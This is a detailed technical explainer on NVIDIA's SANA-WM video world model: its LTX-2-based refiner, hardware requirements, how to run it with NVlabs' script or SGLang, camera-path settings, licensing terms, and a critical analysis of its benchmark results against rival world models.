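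Language models also lose little accuracy in the conversion. Huang, Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, stays within about 1% of its eight-bit scores on most tests. One-minute AR video is harder, because rounding errors accumulate from chunk to chunk. Huang, Chen and colleagues attribute the quality of LongLive-2.0 to training the model with four-bit numbers from the start instead of rounding the weights afterwards. Zhu and colleagues don't say which approach they used for SANA-WM, and they publish no comparison of its picture or camera accuracy at four and 16 bits.

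## Cleaning up the picture with a second model

The generator's video has soft textures and distorted objects, even at 16 bits and with all 60 denoising steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute these flaws to limited training data and compute. They repair the video with the refiner, a 17-billion-parameter model that adds noise to the finished latent frames and then removes it in three steps.

Heavy compression makes the generator's task harder, because a small error in one token's numbers can spoil a block of pixels over eight frames. NVIDIA's February 2026 post *Bet Small to Win Big* shows this effect in a SANA-Video clip of an astronaut hatching from an egg on the Moon. The face inside the helmet and the grain of the cracking shell both came out smooth.

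The VAE itself causes some of this blur. When NVIDIA compressed and restored real videos, Wan's VAE reproduced the originals more accurately (34.15 decibels) than the LTX-2 VAE (32.41). The refiner can't recover that loss, because its output goes through the same LTX-2 VAE. It can only improve the 128 numbers in each token, which a larger model should be able to do.

### Why a model six times larger adds little time

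The refiner has 6.5 times as many parameters as the generator but makes far fewer passes. It runs for three steps, each of which takes one pass if guidance is off, as it is in Hugging Face's example for LTX-2's own second stage. By parameter count, three refiner passes take about as much compute as 20 generator passes, or a sixth of the 120 that the generator makes.

The measured slowdown is even smaller. The refiner reduces the AR variant's output on eight H100s from 24.1 to 22.0 clips an hour, so each clip takes about 10% longer.

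The refiner adds relatively little time only when the generator is slow. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured 22.4 frames a second on an H200 for the four-step streaming variant alone and 7.7 with whole-clip refinement. At those speeds, a minute of video would take 43 seconds without the refiner and 125 seconds with it, so the refiner would account for about two thirds of the total time.

### Starting from a noisy draft

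The idea comes from Lightricks's LTX models. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski et al., 2026) generates a small draft, enlarges its latent frames and then uses the same model to add detail. SANA-WM's draft is already full size, so SANA-WM skips the enlargement.

The refiner starts from a mixture of the draft and random noise ε:

x_start = (1 − s)·x_draft + s·ε

The starting noise level s is 0.909375, a value Zhu and colleagues took from LTX-2. The mixture is therefore 9% draft and 91% noise. In training, every draft has a clean target, x_clean. The program picks a noise level σ between 0 and s and takes the matching point on the straight line from the target to the mixture:

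α = σ/s

x_σ = (1 − α)·x_clean + α·x_start

The network receives this point, the value of σ and the conditions. It learns to predict the velocity along the line:

v = (x_start − x_clean)/s

The method is called truncated flow matching because σ stops at 0.909 instead of going up to 1.

Take a single number that is 1 in the draft and should be 1.5, and let the noise be 0.4. The mixture is 0.0906 × 1 + 0.9094 × 0.4 = 0.454, and the velocity is (0.454 − 1.5)/0.9094 = −1.150. The refiner moves against the velocity as σ falls from 0.909 to 0.725, then to 0.422 and finally to 0:

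| Noise level σ | Value |
| - | - |
| 0.909 | 0.454 |
| 0.725 | 0.666 |
| 0.422 | 1.015 |
| 0 | 1.500 |

Here the velocity is exact, so one step would have been enough. In practice the network estimates the velocity from a noisy input, and each step gives it a cleaner input.

Substituting the mixture into the velocity shows how little the task differs from ordinary flow matching:

v = (ε − x_clean) + ((1 − s)/s)·(x_draft − x_clean)

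The first part is the usual flow-matching target, and the second is the draft's error multiplied by about 0.1. LTX-2 can already predict the first part, so the fine-tuning only has to add a fairly small correction.

9% of the draft is enough to preserve a scene's layout while the refiner redraws fine texture. If the draft and the noise vary by similar amounts, the noise in any one number is ten times as strong as the signal. But the noise is independent from number to number, while a wall or a doorway forms a pattern across thousands of them. A pattern that covers n numbers stands out √n times as clearly as a single number, so over 10,000 numbers, or about 80 tokens, it is ten times as strong as the noise. A detail confined to one token is only about as strong as the noise, so the refiner has to invent much of it.

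The refiner needs that faint trace of the draft. When NVIDIA started an LTX-2 refiner from pure noise and prompted it for a cat and a dog baking a cake, it produced a scene with no coherent structure in four steps.

### A clean frame as an anchor

A model that redraws so much could also change the colour of a building or the style of the whole picture. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues place a noise-free piece of the target at the front of the sequence as a reference. The other tokens can use these reference tokens through attention, but the reference tokens stay fixed and don't count towards the training loss.

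When a user runs the model, there is no clean target, so the first latent frame, which encodes the user's image, serves as the reference. The whole-clip refiner then drops this frame from its output, so a request for 321 frames returns 320, according to SGLang's guide. The reference covers only what the starting image shows. If the camera enters another room after thirty seconds, the refiner has no clean picture of that room to copy from.

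The SANA-WM paper also lists text and the camera path among the refiner's inputs. lawrence-cj describes the refiner in the Diffusers version as LTX-2's video transformer with its text components, and mentions no camera module. That version may get the camera's movement only from the draft.

### Training on one model and merging into another

Training the refiner requires pairs of flawed and clean latents that show the same scene. Zhu and colleagues used synthetic pairs, which they don't describe further, and real videos that they shrank and enlarged again. This resizing blurs a video but doesn't distort or move the objects in it, so the real videos can teach the refiner to sharpen. Its ability to repair distorted objects probably depends on the synthetic pairs.

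Instead of adjusting all 17 billion parameters, the team trained LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has 384 columns and A has 384 rows, which is why the adapter has rank 384. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, B and A together hold 3.1 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The adapters cover the attention projections and the feed-forward layers.

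LTX-2 has a version that takes many steps and a distilled version that takes few. The team wanted the speed of the distilled version, but training it directly was unstable. They therefore trained the adapters on the multi-step version and added the resulting BA to the distilled weights, with no further training. This can work because the two versions are closely related, so a correction for one is likely to suit the other. That isn't mathematically guaranteed, and the evidence for the merge is the finished refiner's test scores.

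### The original refiner on the same drafts

Zhu and colleagues also ran the original LTX-2.3 refiner, without their adapters, on the same one-minute drafts from the AR variant. The motion score is VBench's "dynamic degree". Higher is better for the overall score and imaging quality, and lower is better for rotation error.

| Paths | Refiner | VBench overall | Imaging quality | Motion score | Rotation error |
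| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Simple | None | 79.29 | 69.69 | 72.50 | 7.59° |
| Simple | Original LTX-2.3 | 71.37 | 38.16 | 0 | 8.65° |
| Simple | Adapted | 80.62 | 72.12 | 61.25 | 4.50° |
| Hard | None | 79.60 | 69.12 | 92.50 | 10.02° |
| Hard | Original LTX-2.3 | 71.16 | 37.17 | 0 | 27.38° |
| Hard | Adapted | 81.89 | 71.38 | 91.25 | 8.34° |

The original refiner made the videos worse overall. Its motion score of 0 means that VBench classified none of its clips as moving, although every path moves the camera. The overall score fell by only about eight points because a nearly still picture scores well on some of the other measures. On simple paths, the original refiner scored 94.25 for subject consistency, compared with 88.62 for the adapted one.

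The refiner probably failed because the clips were too long. LTX-2 generates up to about 20 seconds of video, and HaCohen and colleagues warn that longer sequences can drift. Their pipeline also refines video in overlapping tiles, divided in both time and space, whereas this test gave the refiner all 60 seconds at once. The result is good evidence that refining a full minute in a single pass requires adaptation. It doesn't show whether the original refiner could have handled the same video in short tiles, which would have avoided the adaptation. Zhu and colleagues didn't report testing this.

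### What changes besides sharpness

The adapted refiner makes the picture more stable. It cuts the loss of imaging quality over the minute from 3.79 to 1.17 points on simple paths and from 3.09 to 0.31 on hard ones.

Camera accuracy also improves, even though the refiner starts from a draft whose camera movement is already set. The refiner may straighten geometry that warped in the draft. Part of the gain could also come from the measurement, because the test recovers the camera path from the generated frames, and clearer frames may be easier to track. The refined AR variant still follows the path less accurately than the unrefined bidirectional variant. Zhu and colleagues publish no scores for the bidirectional variant with the refiner, the combination NVIDIA released first.

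The refiner lowers the motion score on simple paths from 72.5 to 61.25, which means VBench counts 49 of the 80 clips as moving instead of 58. On hard paths, the count drops only from 74 to 73. The refiner may be suppressing real movement, such as swaying leaves or people walking, or removing flicker and wobble that VBench had counted as motion. The second explanation fits the better camera accuracy. It also fits the bidirectional variant, which follows the path most closely but has a motion score of only 45 on simple paths. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so anyone who needs lively scenes may want to compare clips with and without the refiner.

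Invented detail can also differ between two views of the same place. On simple paths, when the camera returns to an earlier viewpoint, refinement slightly improves the pixel-by-pixel match between the two views, from 14.16 to 14.46 decibels. But SSIM, which compares local structure, worsens from 0.333 to 0.292.

### How many parameters the full system has

The "2.6B" in SANA-WM's description counts only the generator's parameters. Zhu and colleagues list the refined system as "2.6B+17B" in their main comparison, but as "2.6B" in their table on scene memory. The best scores in both the camera and picture-quality comparisons with other models come from the refined system, which has nearly 20 billion parameters.

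The 17 billion figure is hard to match with other sources. HaCohen and colleagues report that LTX-2 has 19 billion parameters, 14 billion for video and 5 billion for sound. The refiner files listed in NVlabs' guide take up 38 GB, which is also 19 billion parameters at two bytes each. SANA-WM produces no sound, so the files probably still contain an audio branch that it doesn't need. In its earlier work with SANA-Video, NVIDIA fed that branch zeros with added noise.

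The system also needs two language models to process the prompt. The generator uses a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters, and LTX-2 was built around Gemma 3, which has 12 billion. Including the generator and the refiner, the total is roughly 34 billion parameters. The language models add little time because they process the prompt only once, but they need storage and memory.

Users can skip the refiner and decode the draft directly, which NVlabs describes as faster but lower in quality. Zhu and colleagues suggest testing camera paths this way and refining only the promising clips.

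### Whole-clip and chunk-wise refinement

Whole-clip refinement processes all the latent frames together, so the refiner can compare a doorway at second ten with the same doorway at second fifty. The refiner can't start until the generator has finished, and the number of token comparisons grows with the square of the clip's length. SGLang's guide uses this method for the bidirectional checkpoint.

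Chunk-wise refinement, the guide's default for the streaming checkpoint, handles three latent frames at a time. For each chunk, the refiner can use the first latent frame and up to ten recently refined ones, or about five seconds of video. After each chunk, it makes one more pass to store the chunk's keys and values for the next. The work per chunk stays constant, so the total grows in proportion to the clip's length. This is the only practical choice for live video, but the refiner can no longer use the frames from twenty seconds earlier when, for example, a doorway comes back into view.

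Chunk-wise refinement needs far fewer attention comparisons than whole-clip refinement but is only slightly faster. For a minute of video, whole-clip attention compares 121 × 121 = 14,641 pairs of latent frames per step. Chunk-wise attention uses forty chunks of three frames, and each frame attends to at most 14, so it compares no more than 1,680 pairs. Yet Chen, Chen and colleagues measured 8.3 frames a second with chunk-wise refinement and 7.7 with whole-clip refinement. The extra pass takes time, small chunks probably slow the GPU down as they do in the AR variant, and much of the network's computation doesn't depend on how many frames each token attends to.

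Sources disagree about whether the refiner was trained to process a whole clip at once or in chunks. The SANA-WM paper describes repairs across the full minute and leaves robust streaming refiners to future work. Efficient Large Model likewise calls the refiner "sink-bidirectional", which implies that frames can draw on later ones. But lawrence-cj switched the Diffusers version to chunks in June 2026, saying the model had not been trained to take a full sequence at once. Independent tests by Chen, Chen and colleagues favour the paper's account, at least for camera control. Whole-clip refinement cut the streaming variant's rotation error on simple paths from 19.7 to 11.4 degrees, while chunk-wise refinement raised it to 20.9.

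Speed was another reason for the switch. In the Diffusers version, one whole-clip step on 321 frames took about 21 minutes on an H100. The paper's throughput figures imply about two minutes for all three steps on a clip three times as long. Chunk-wise refinement of a 50-second clip took 31 minutes in the Diffusers version. The test moved parts of the model between the GPU and main memory to save space, which may explain some of the delay. These early timings are therefore a poor guide to the refiner's speed in NVIDIA's own code.

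## Running the released model

NVlabs' repository includes a script for running SANA-WM, and SGLang offers a server. In June 2026, NVlabs' guide covered only the bidirectional checkpoint. SGLang's guide now covers that checkpoint and the streaming one. Neither guide has instructions for the 60-step AR checkpoint, the variant used for the paper's main scores.

GitPedia lists a demo hosted by the company Reactor that lets users try the model without installing anything. A browser demo by multimodalart on Hugging Face runs the bidirectional checkpoint without the refiner, so its picture is softer than the full system's.

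### Whole clip, batch job or live session

SGLang's server has three modes:

| Mode | Checkpoint | Best for | What the user gives up |
| - | - | - | - |
| Whole clip | Bidirectional | The best single clip | The path and length are fixed in advance |
| Batch job | Streaming | Long clips, delivered as one file | Chunks can't draw on later ones, and the path is still fixed |
| Live session | Streaming | Steering the camera during generation | As in a batch job, plus a smaller default picture |

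The bidirectional checkpoint is the obvious choice for a planned shot of up to a minute. The streaming checkpoint is much faster, and a preview made with it can show whether a camera path makes sense. But the two checkpoints have different weights, so they will generate different content in parts of the scene the camera hasn't yet shown.

In a live session, the user's program sends camera moves over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, and receives frames as the server finishes them. The model generates video in 1.5-second chunks, so a key press can't affect the chunk already in progress. Unless the program requests a specific number of frames, the video continues until the program disconnects or the session reaches a set number of chunks. Replaying the same key presses as a batch job won't reproduce the session exactly. SGLang's *Realtime and Causal Video Models*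 shows that users of LingBot World, which SGLang's server also hosts, can change the prompt during a session, while SANA-WM accepts only camera moves.

Live mode uses the refiner whenever its files are present, which can make generation too slow to watch the video as it arrives. In the H200 tests by Chen, Chen and colleagues, the streaming variant kept up with playback on its own but ran at about half playback speed with chunk-wise refinement. SGLang's guide describes a setting that skips the refiner, and it recommends eight GPUs for a faster session. Live mode defaults to 832 by 480 pixels, 44% of the full-size pixel count, to reduce the delay.

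The connection can be a bottleneck too. By default, the server sends uncompressed frames of 2.7 MB each at full size, which takes about 350 megabits a second. Requesting JPEG or WebP frames is better over anything slower than a local network.

By default, the softmax blocks keep the first latent frame and a window of two earlier chunks, about three seconds of video. Enlarging this window in a live session takes little extra memory. According to SGLang, a larger window preserves more history but takes more computation. The larger window may not help much if the model never trained with one that size.

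### The RTX 5090 version is not available

NVIDIA does not appear to have released the four-bit version that denoises a minute of video in 34 seconds on an RTX 5090. NVlabs' guide mentions it but lists no file for it. GitPedia's June copy of the repository's news doesn't mention a release, and SGLang's guide lists only the bidirectional and streaming checkpoints.

The four-bit models that the repository advertises for laptops with less than 8 GB of GPU memory are SANA image models, which NVIDIA released in January 2025. SGLang can compress the attention cache to four or two bits for LingBot World, but not for SANA-WM. For now, an RTX 5090 owner has to run SANA-WM's 16-bit streaming checkpoint, and Zhu and colleagues' tables don't list its speed or memory use on that card.

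### Disk space and GPU memory

The full bidirectional system takes up about 96 GB on disk:

| Files | Size | Needed without the refiner? |
| - | - | - |
| Generator | 10 GB | Yes |
| VAE | 2 GB | Yes |
| Refiner | 38 GB | No |
| Refiner's text encoder (Gemma 3) | 46 GB | No |

The script downloads these files when it first needs them, along with the generator's own text encoder, Gemma 2, which adds a few gigabytes. The generator's file has "1600m" in its name, and its weights shrink to about 5 GB when the program loads them at 16 bits.

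SGLang converts the download into a different folder layout, so it may need space for a second copy of some files. Its guide says the download needs no login, but according to *SANA-WM_bidirectional Overlay*, the page for one version of the conversion, that version uses Google's own copy of Gemma 2, which users can download only after accepting Google's licence on Hugging Face. An access error at this stage is therefore probably about Gemma, not SANA-WM. NVlabs' script avoids the problem by using a public copy of Gemma.

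Zhu and colleagues measured peak GPU memory for one-minute clips:

| System | Peak memory |
| - | - |
| Bidirectional, no refiner | 49.2 GB |
| AR, no refiner | 51.1 GB |
| AR with refiner | 74.7 GB |

An 80 GB card such as the H100 can run all three. A 48 GB card has slightly too little memory to generate a full minute of video, even without the refiner.

Offloading moves parts of the system to the computer's main memory while they aren't in use. NVlabs' script has one option to offload the VAE and another to load the refiner only when it is needed. SGLang can offload the generator and the text encoder, and offloads more by default on GPUs with less than 30 GB of memory.

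Even with these options, the refiner won't fit on every card. Its 14 billion video parameters take up 28 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for a 24 GB card and leaves little room on a 32 GB one. Owners of such cards will probably have to skip refinement. Without the refiner, shortening the clip should save more memory than offloading, because the generator's weights are only a small part of the 49 GB. In the team's tests on five-second clips, an earlier version of the hybrid model, without camera control, peaked at 5.7 GiB during a denoising step.

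lawrence-cj's tests of the Diffusers version on an H100 give a rough idea of running times. With offloading and 30 denoising steps, the generator took just under two minutes for a 20-second clip and five and a half minutes for a 50-second one. The usual 60 steps should take about twice as long. Refinement took much longer in that version, but it can save its progress after every chunk and resume if interrupted.

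### A 20-second clip, step by step

The user first downloads the NVlabs repository and runs its setup script, which installs the required packages. The generator then needs an image and a text file with the prompt. For a picture named street.png, the command could be:

```
python inference_video_scripts/inference_sana_wm.py \
  --image street.png --prompt street.txt \
  --action "w-80,jw-40,w-40,lw-60,w-100" \
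  --num_frames 321 --output_dir results/street
```

At the script's default speeds of 0.05 units and 1.2 degrees per frame, the camera path looks like this:

| Segment | Movement | Time | Distance | Turn |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| w-80 | Forward | 5 s | 4 m | – |
| jw-40 | Forward while turning left | 2.5 s | 2 m | 48° left |
| w-40 | Forward | 2.5 s | 2 m | – |
| lw-60 | Forward while turning right | 3.75 s | 3 m | 72° right |
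| w-100 | Forward | 6.25 s | 5 m | – |
| Total | | 20 s | 16 m | 24° right |

The distances hold if one unit is a metre, as in the training data. The segments add up to 320 frames, and the starting image makes 321. Because of how the VAE groups frames, the total must be one more than a multiple of eight. A full minute therefore needs 961 frames and an action string that adds up to 960.

The script scales the image to fill a frame 1,280 pixels wide and 704 high, then crops the excess. A landscape photo usually loses little, but an upright phone picture of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels keeps only the middle 31% of its height. It's better to crop such a picture by hand first.

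The prompt should describe the place and leave out camera movements, because SANA-WM was trained on captions without them. The prompts in Zhu and colleagues' own tests describe the layout, materials, lighting and anything that moves by itself. "A wet cobbled street at dusk, lit shop windows, a few people with umbrellas" follows that pattern. SGLang's examples show where the prompt goes in the request, but their prompts, such as "a camera moving forward and turning left", are poor ones to copy.

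Users can also ignore the short Diffusers example at the top of Efficient Large Model's page for the bidirectional checkpoint. Its prompt describes a man playing a red electric guitar, and it includes no camera path. The LTX-2.3 page has the same prompt and image, so the example is evidently a generic template. The Diffusers version that lawrence-cj proposed in June uses a separate, converted copy of the weights.

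### The default camera is faster than the one in the tests

At 16 frames a second, the default settings move the camera 0.8 metres and turn it 19.2 degrees each second. In the main tests, Zhu and colleagues capped these speeds at 0.4 metres and 12 degrees a second. The published accuracy scores therefore don't cover camera moves at the default speeds.

To stay within both limits, the user can set the rotation speed to 0.75 degrees per frame and the translation speed to 0.025. The 48-degree turn then takes 64 frames instead of 40, and a full circle takes 30 seconds. The limits come from the tests, and the model may well handle faster movement. But if a clip warps during a turn, the user can easily try slowing down.

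The tests also limited the camera's travel to 60% of the median distance to the objects in the starting image, and slowed the camera down if its path ran into something. In a room where that distance is three metres, the camera could travel at most 1.8 metres in a minute. The example above travels 16 metres and would go through the wall. NVlabs' guide lists no option that checks for collisions, so the user has to judge from the starting image how much space there is.

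### Supplying the path as matrices

Users who want to raise the camera, roll it sideways or copy the path of a real camera can give NVlabs' script a NumPy file with one four-by-four matrix per frame instead of an action string. The matrix converts the camera's coordinates into the world's. Its upper left three-by-three block holds the rotation, and the right-hand column the position. If the world's axes match those of the first camera (right, down and forward), this matrix places the camera one metre above its start, still looking straight ahead:

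```
1  0  0   0
0  1  0  -1
0  0  1   0
0  0  0   1
```

The −1 means "up" because the second axis points down. A ten-second crane shot to that height would lower this number by 0.00625 in each of 160 steps. Many 3D programs use an axis that points up, so a camera path exported from one may sink where it should rise. SGLang also accepts matrices, but the examples of web requests in its guide use only action strings.

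The lens data go into a second file, as two focal lengths and an image centre. NVlabs' script reads these as pixels of the original image, before scaling and cropping. lawrence-cj's example uses a focal length of 800 and a centre at (845, 464), which fits an image of 1,690 by 928 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 93 degrees. Scaled to the output size, the focal length is about 607. If the user entered 607 by mistake, the field of view would be 109 degrees, which is within the limits the script enforces, so the script would run without a warning or error.

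If the user doesn't supply lens data, NVlabs' script estimates it from the image with Pi3X, while SGLang's live mode assumes a centred lens based on the image's size. If the lens data is wrong, a turn may look too small or too large for the scene, or the perspective may drift away from that of the starting image. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide, for example, a 10-degree turn shifts the centre of the view by 113 pixels if the lens covers 90 degrees, but by 195 pixels if it covers 60.

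### When the result looks wrong

Several common problems come from default settings, which differ between the two programs:

| What happens | Likely cause | What to do |
| - | - | - |
| A 20-second clip lasts 13.4 seconds and everything moves too fast | SGLang's web requests default to 24 frames a second | Set the frame rate to 16 |
| The clip stops after 3 or 10 seconds | The default length is 49 frames in SGLang and 161 in NVlabs' script | Set the number of frames |
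| The program rejects or changes the length | The number isn't a multiple of eight plus one | Use 161, 321 or 961, for example |
| The bidirectional picture is worse in SGLang than in NVlabs' script | SGLang defaults to 20 steps and a guidance scale of 4.5 | Set 60 steps and 5.0 |
| A sideways move becomes a curve | SGLang turns the camera when it moves left or right | Use NVlabs' script or supply matrices |
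| The same action string covers less ground in SGLang | The default speed is 0.04 units per frame, not 0.05 | Set the speed |
| The live picture is small | Live mode defaults to 832 by 480 | Request 1280x704 |

A clip encoded at 24 frames a second contains the same frames as one encoded at the correct rate, so changing its playback rate in a video editor fixes it without running the model again.

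The first three segments of the example add up to exactly 160 frames, so at the default length of 161 frames the clip would end just before the right turn. The user might then conclude that SANA-WM had ignored the command.

SGLang is designed to turn the camera when it moves sideways. The guide gives this coupling a coefficient of 0.4, which probably means the camera turns at 40% of its normal turning speed. If so, holding "d" for 40 frames would turn the camera right by about 19 degrees.

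Raising the guidance scale, which controls how strongly each denoising step follows the prompt, has no effect on the streaming checkpoint. SGLang keeps guidance off for that checkpoint unless the server's configuration turns it on.

### Licences for the code, the weights and the paper

NVIDIA's own parts of SANA-WM allow commercial use, but the released system can't run on those alone:

| Part | Licence | Commercial use |
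| - | - | - |
| NVlabs' code | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| Generator weights | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| VAE and refiner | LTX-2 Community License | Free below $10 million in annual revenue |
| Pi3X weights, for estimating the lens | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Not allowed |
| The SANA-WM paper | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Not allowed, but covers only the paper |

Efficient Large Model's page lists the weights under Apache 2.0, except for the refiner and the VAE, which keep the LTX-2 terms. The paper's text and figures are under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which people sometimes mistake for the model's licence. Clauday's *NVIDIA Open-Sources SANA-WM, a Minute of 720p Video on One GPU*, for example, makes this mistake and concludes that commercial deployment "needs paperwork".

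Under Lightricks' *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026), an organisation with annual revenue of at least $10 million, including that of its parent companies and subsidiaries, must buy a licence to use LTX-2 or anything derived from it. This applies even without the refiner, because every SANA-WM video passes through the LTX-2 VAE. For commercial use without a licence, Lightricks can claim the unpaid fees plus damages of twice that amount.

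Companies below the threshold can host the models themselves, fine-tune them and use them commercially for free, according to LTX's website. It is less clear whether large universities need the paid licence. The agreement defines an "entity" as any individual or legal entity and makes no exception for non-profit research, although it calls the paid version a "commercial use" licence. Someone at a Japanese public university asked about this on the LTX-2.3 discussion board, in *Clarification on LTX-2 Community License applicability to a public university*. A large university should get a written answer from Lightricks.

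The agreement also restricts what users of any size may do with the videos. They must disclose that published videos are machine-generated, and they may not use any of the videos for military purposes. Commercial users may not train machine learning models on the output, except derivatives of LTX-2. A company would therefore seem to need separate permission to train a robot's control model on generated video, which is one of the main uses people have in mind for SANA-WM. Anyone who offers SANA-WM as an online service must pass these restrictions on to their users.

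Pi3X is easier to avoid because NVlabs' script uses it only if the user supplies no lens data. Commercial users should therefore always supply that data. The two Gemma text encoders are covered by Google's own terms, which a company should also check before building a product on SANA-WM.

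## Reading NVIDIA's test results

NVIDIA's tests give good evidence that SANA-WM follows a camera path more closely than four other open world models, while using far less hardware. Its image quality roughly matches the best of them. Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on SANA-WM-Bench, a benchmark they built themselves, and used the 60-step AR variant for the main comparison. Their two headline speed figures, "36×" and 34 seconds, come from different variants on different GPUs.

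### Eighty scenes, two paths each

Every test clip starts from one of 80 images that the team made with Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. There are 20 each of game-style scenes, interiors, cities and natural landscapes. Qwen3.5 wrote the prompts, which, like the training captions, leave out camera movement. None of the images is a photograph, so the test doesn't directly measure how well SANA-WM continues a user's own photo.

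Each image has a simple path and a hard path, both a minute long, and every model makes one video per path. The simple paths are arcs, S-curves, figure eights and routes that double back. The hard paths add larger turns, steep views up and down, double loops and crane-like climbs. The simple and hard sets have ten path templates each, so eight images share each template on average.

The "hard" set has the same speed limits as the other set. The camera turns at most 12 degrees a second and moves at most 0.4 metres a second, so even a "whip pan", normally a very quick swing, takes at least 7.5 seconds to turn 90 degrees. If the camera would come within 30 centimetres of a surface, the program lowers the speed limit by 30% and builds the path again, up to three times.

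### How the test measures camera error

A generated video comes without camera data, so Pi3X first estimates where the camera was in each sampled frame. The program then fits this recovered path to the requested one. It looks for the scale factor s, rotation Q and shift b that minimise

Σₜ ‖pₜ − (sQp̂ₜ + b)‖²

where pₜ is the requested position at frame t and p̂ₜ the recovered one. After the fit, each frame has a requested orientation Rₜ and position pₜ, and an aligned orientation R̃ₜ and position p̃ₜ. The scores are averages over the frames:

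Rotation error: arccos((tr(RₜᵀR̃ₜ) − 1)/2)

Translation error: ‖pₜ − p̃ₜ‖

Combined error (CamMC): ‖[Rₜ | pₜ] − [R̃ₜ | p̃ₜ]‖

The rotation error is the angle the camera would have to turn to face the right way. With a 90-degree field of view, an error of 4.5 degrees shifts the centre of a 1,280-pixel-wide frame by 50 pixels, and an error of 10.5 degrees shifts it by almost 120.

The translation error is harder to interpret. The benchmark guide, NVIDIA's *SANA-WM 80-Scene Benchmark*, takes it from a field labelled "relative" without explaining what it is relative to, so a value of 1.39 doesn't necessarily mean 1.39 metres.

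The combined error adds little information because translation error dominates it. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two pose matrices. A rotation error of θ contributes 2√2 sin(θ/2), which is only 0.11 for 4.5 degrees. With a translation error of 1.39, the combined error is √(1.39² + 0.11²) ≈ 1.39, close to the 1.41 that Zhu and colleagues report for refined SANA-WM on simple paths.

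### SANA-WM and four other models

The team ran all five models in their slower autoregressive modes, without distillation. In each cell below, the first number is for simple paths and the second is for hard ones. Lower values for both errors and higher VBench scores are better.

| Model | Parameters | Picture | Rotation error | Translation error | VBench overall |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Infinite-World | 1.3B | 480p | 16.55° / 41.31° | 1.98 / 2.49 | 79.18 / 79.51 |
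| LingBot-World | 14B + 14B | 480p | 10.47° / 18.99° | 2.01 / 1.65 | 81.82 / 81.89 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 8B | 480p | 17.89° / 35.46° | 2.36 / 2.34 | 68.82 / 70.46 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 5B | 720p | 12.96° / 18.79° | 1.83 / 1.67 | 78.53 / 78.79 |
| SANA-WM (AR) | 2.6B | 720p | 7.59° / 10.02° | 1.59 / 1.66 | 79.29 / 79.60 |
| SANA-WM (AR), refined | 2.6B + 17B | 720p | 4.50° / 8.34° | 1.39 / 1.39 | 80.62 / 81.89 |

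Refined SANA-WM has less than half the rotation error of any other model in the table, and even the unrefined version has a lower rotation error than the rest. Its lead in position accuracy is less secure, because the unrefined version only matches LingBot-World and Matrix-Game 3.0 on hard paths. Those two models have lower translation errors on the hard paths than on the simple ones, so the hard paths seem to be difficult mainly because of their turns.

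SANA-WM ties with LingBot-World on picture quality for hard paths and trails it by 1.2 points on simple ones. NVIDIA says the "VBench overall" figure is VBench's visual quality score, not its total score, which also covers how well a video matches its prompt. The quality score combines seven measures: consistency of the subject, consistency of the background, flicker, smoothness of motion, aesthetic quality, imaging quality, and the share of clips that VBench classifies as moving. The last counts half as much as each of the others. Combining the seven measures using VBench's standard ranges gives exactly the reported 80.62.

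The movement measure accounts for the tie. On hard paths, VBench classified 73 of SANA-WM's 80 refined clips as moving, but only 50 of LingBot-World's. Without that measure, LingBot-World would lead 83.5 to 81.1 on hard paths and 85.2 to 82.2 on simple ones. Because these paths are slow, a clip that VBench doesn't classify as moving hasn't necessarily failed.

LingBot-World was also at a disadvantage. It can generate 720p video, but the team ran it at 480p because a full minute at 720p was more than their eight H100s could handle. Refined SANA-WM has the lowest score of all for matching the prompt, with 11.12 on simple paths compared with 11.78 for LingBot-World and 13.83 for HY-WorldPlay. That score is in the paper's main table but doesn't count towards the overall figure. The abstract's phrase "comparable visual quality" is roughly fair, but LingBot-World has the better picture by most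 of the individual measures.

### Coming back to the same view

The benchmark also stores pairs of moments at which the requested path brings the camera back to nearly the same view. The two positions must be less than half a metre apart and the two viewing angles less than 20 degrees apart. For each video, the program compares up to five of the closest pairs in three ways:

- PSNR compares the frames pixel by pixel. It equals 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
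- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. Higher is better, and identical frames score 1.
- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the frames, which comes closer to what people notice. Lower is better.

A fourth score measures how much image quality drops over the minute. It is VBench's imaging quality score for the first ten seconds minus the score for the last ten, so a value near zero means the picture was about as clean at the end as at the start.

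| Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Loss of imaging quality |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Infinite-World | 12.60 / 12.04 | 0.284 / 0.248 | 0.595 / 0.617 | 6.72 / 4.16 |
| LingBot-World | 14.59 / 14.08 | 0.366 / 0.332 | 0.394 / 0.436 | 0.04 / 0.58 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 12.83 / 13.72 | 0.321 / 0.328 | 0.616 / 0.654 | 23.59 / 25.88 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 12.29 / 12.17 | 0.326 / 0.317 | 0.553 / 0.556 | 2.41 / 0.32 |
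| SANA-WM (AR) | 14.16 / 14.10 | 0.333 / 0.327 | 0.458 / 0.469 | 3.79 / 3.09 |
| SANA-WM (AR), refined | 14.46 / 14.80 | 0.292 / 0.312 | 0.479 / 0.458 | 1.17 / 0.31 |

Zhu and colleagues cite only PSNR for scene memory in the main text. By that measure, refined SANA-WM ranks second on simple paths and first on hard ones. But LingBot-World leads on the other two measures, and refined SANA-WM ranks fourth of the five models by SSIM on both sets of paths.

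PSNR is also the weakest evidence of the three. A score of 14.46 decibels means that pixels typically differ by about 19% of the full range, and so does LingBot-World's 14.59. Blur can raise PSNR, because two blurry pictures of different walls may differ less than two sharp ones. HY-WorldPlay's picture degrades badly by the end of the minute, but it comes third on PSNR and last on LPIPS.

All three revisit scores depend on camera accuracy as well as memory. The program picks frames by their times on the requested path, so a model that reproduces a doorway perfectly but points the camera ten degrees to one side loses points. SANA-WM's accurate camera control therefore probably helps its scores.

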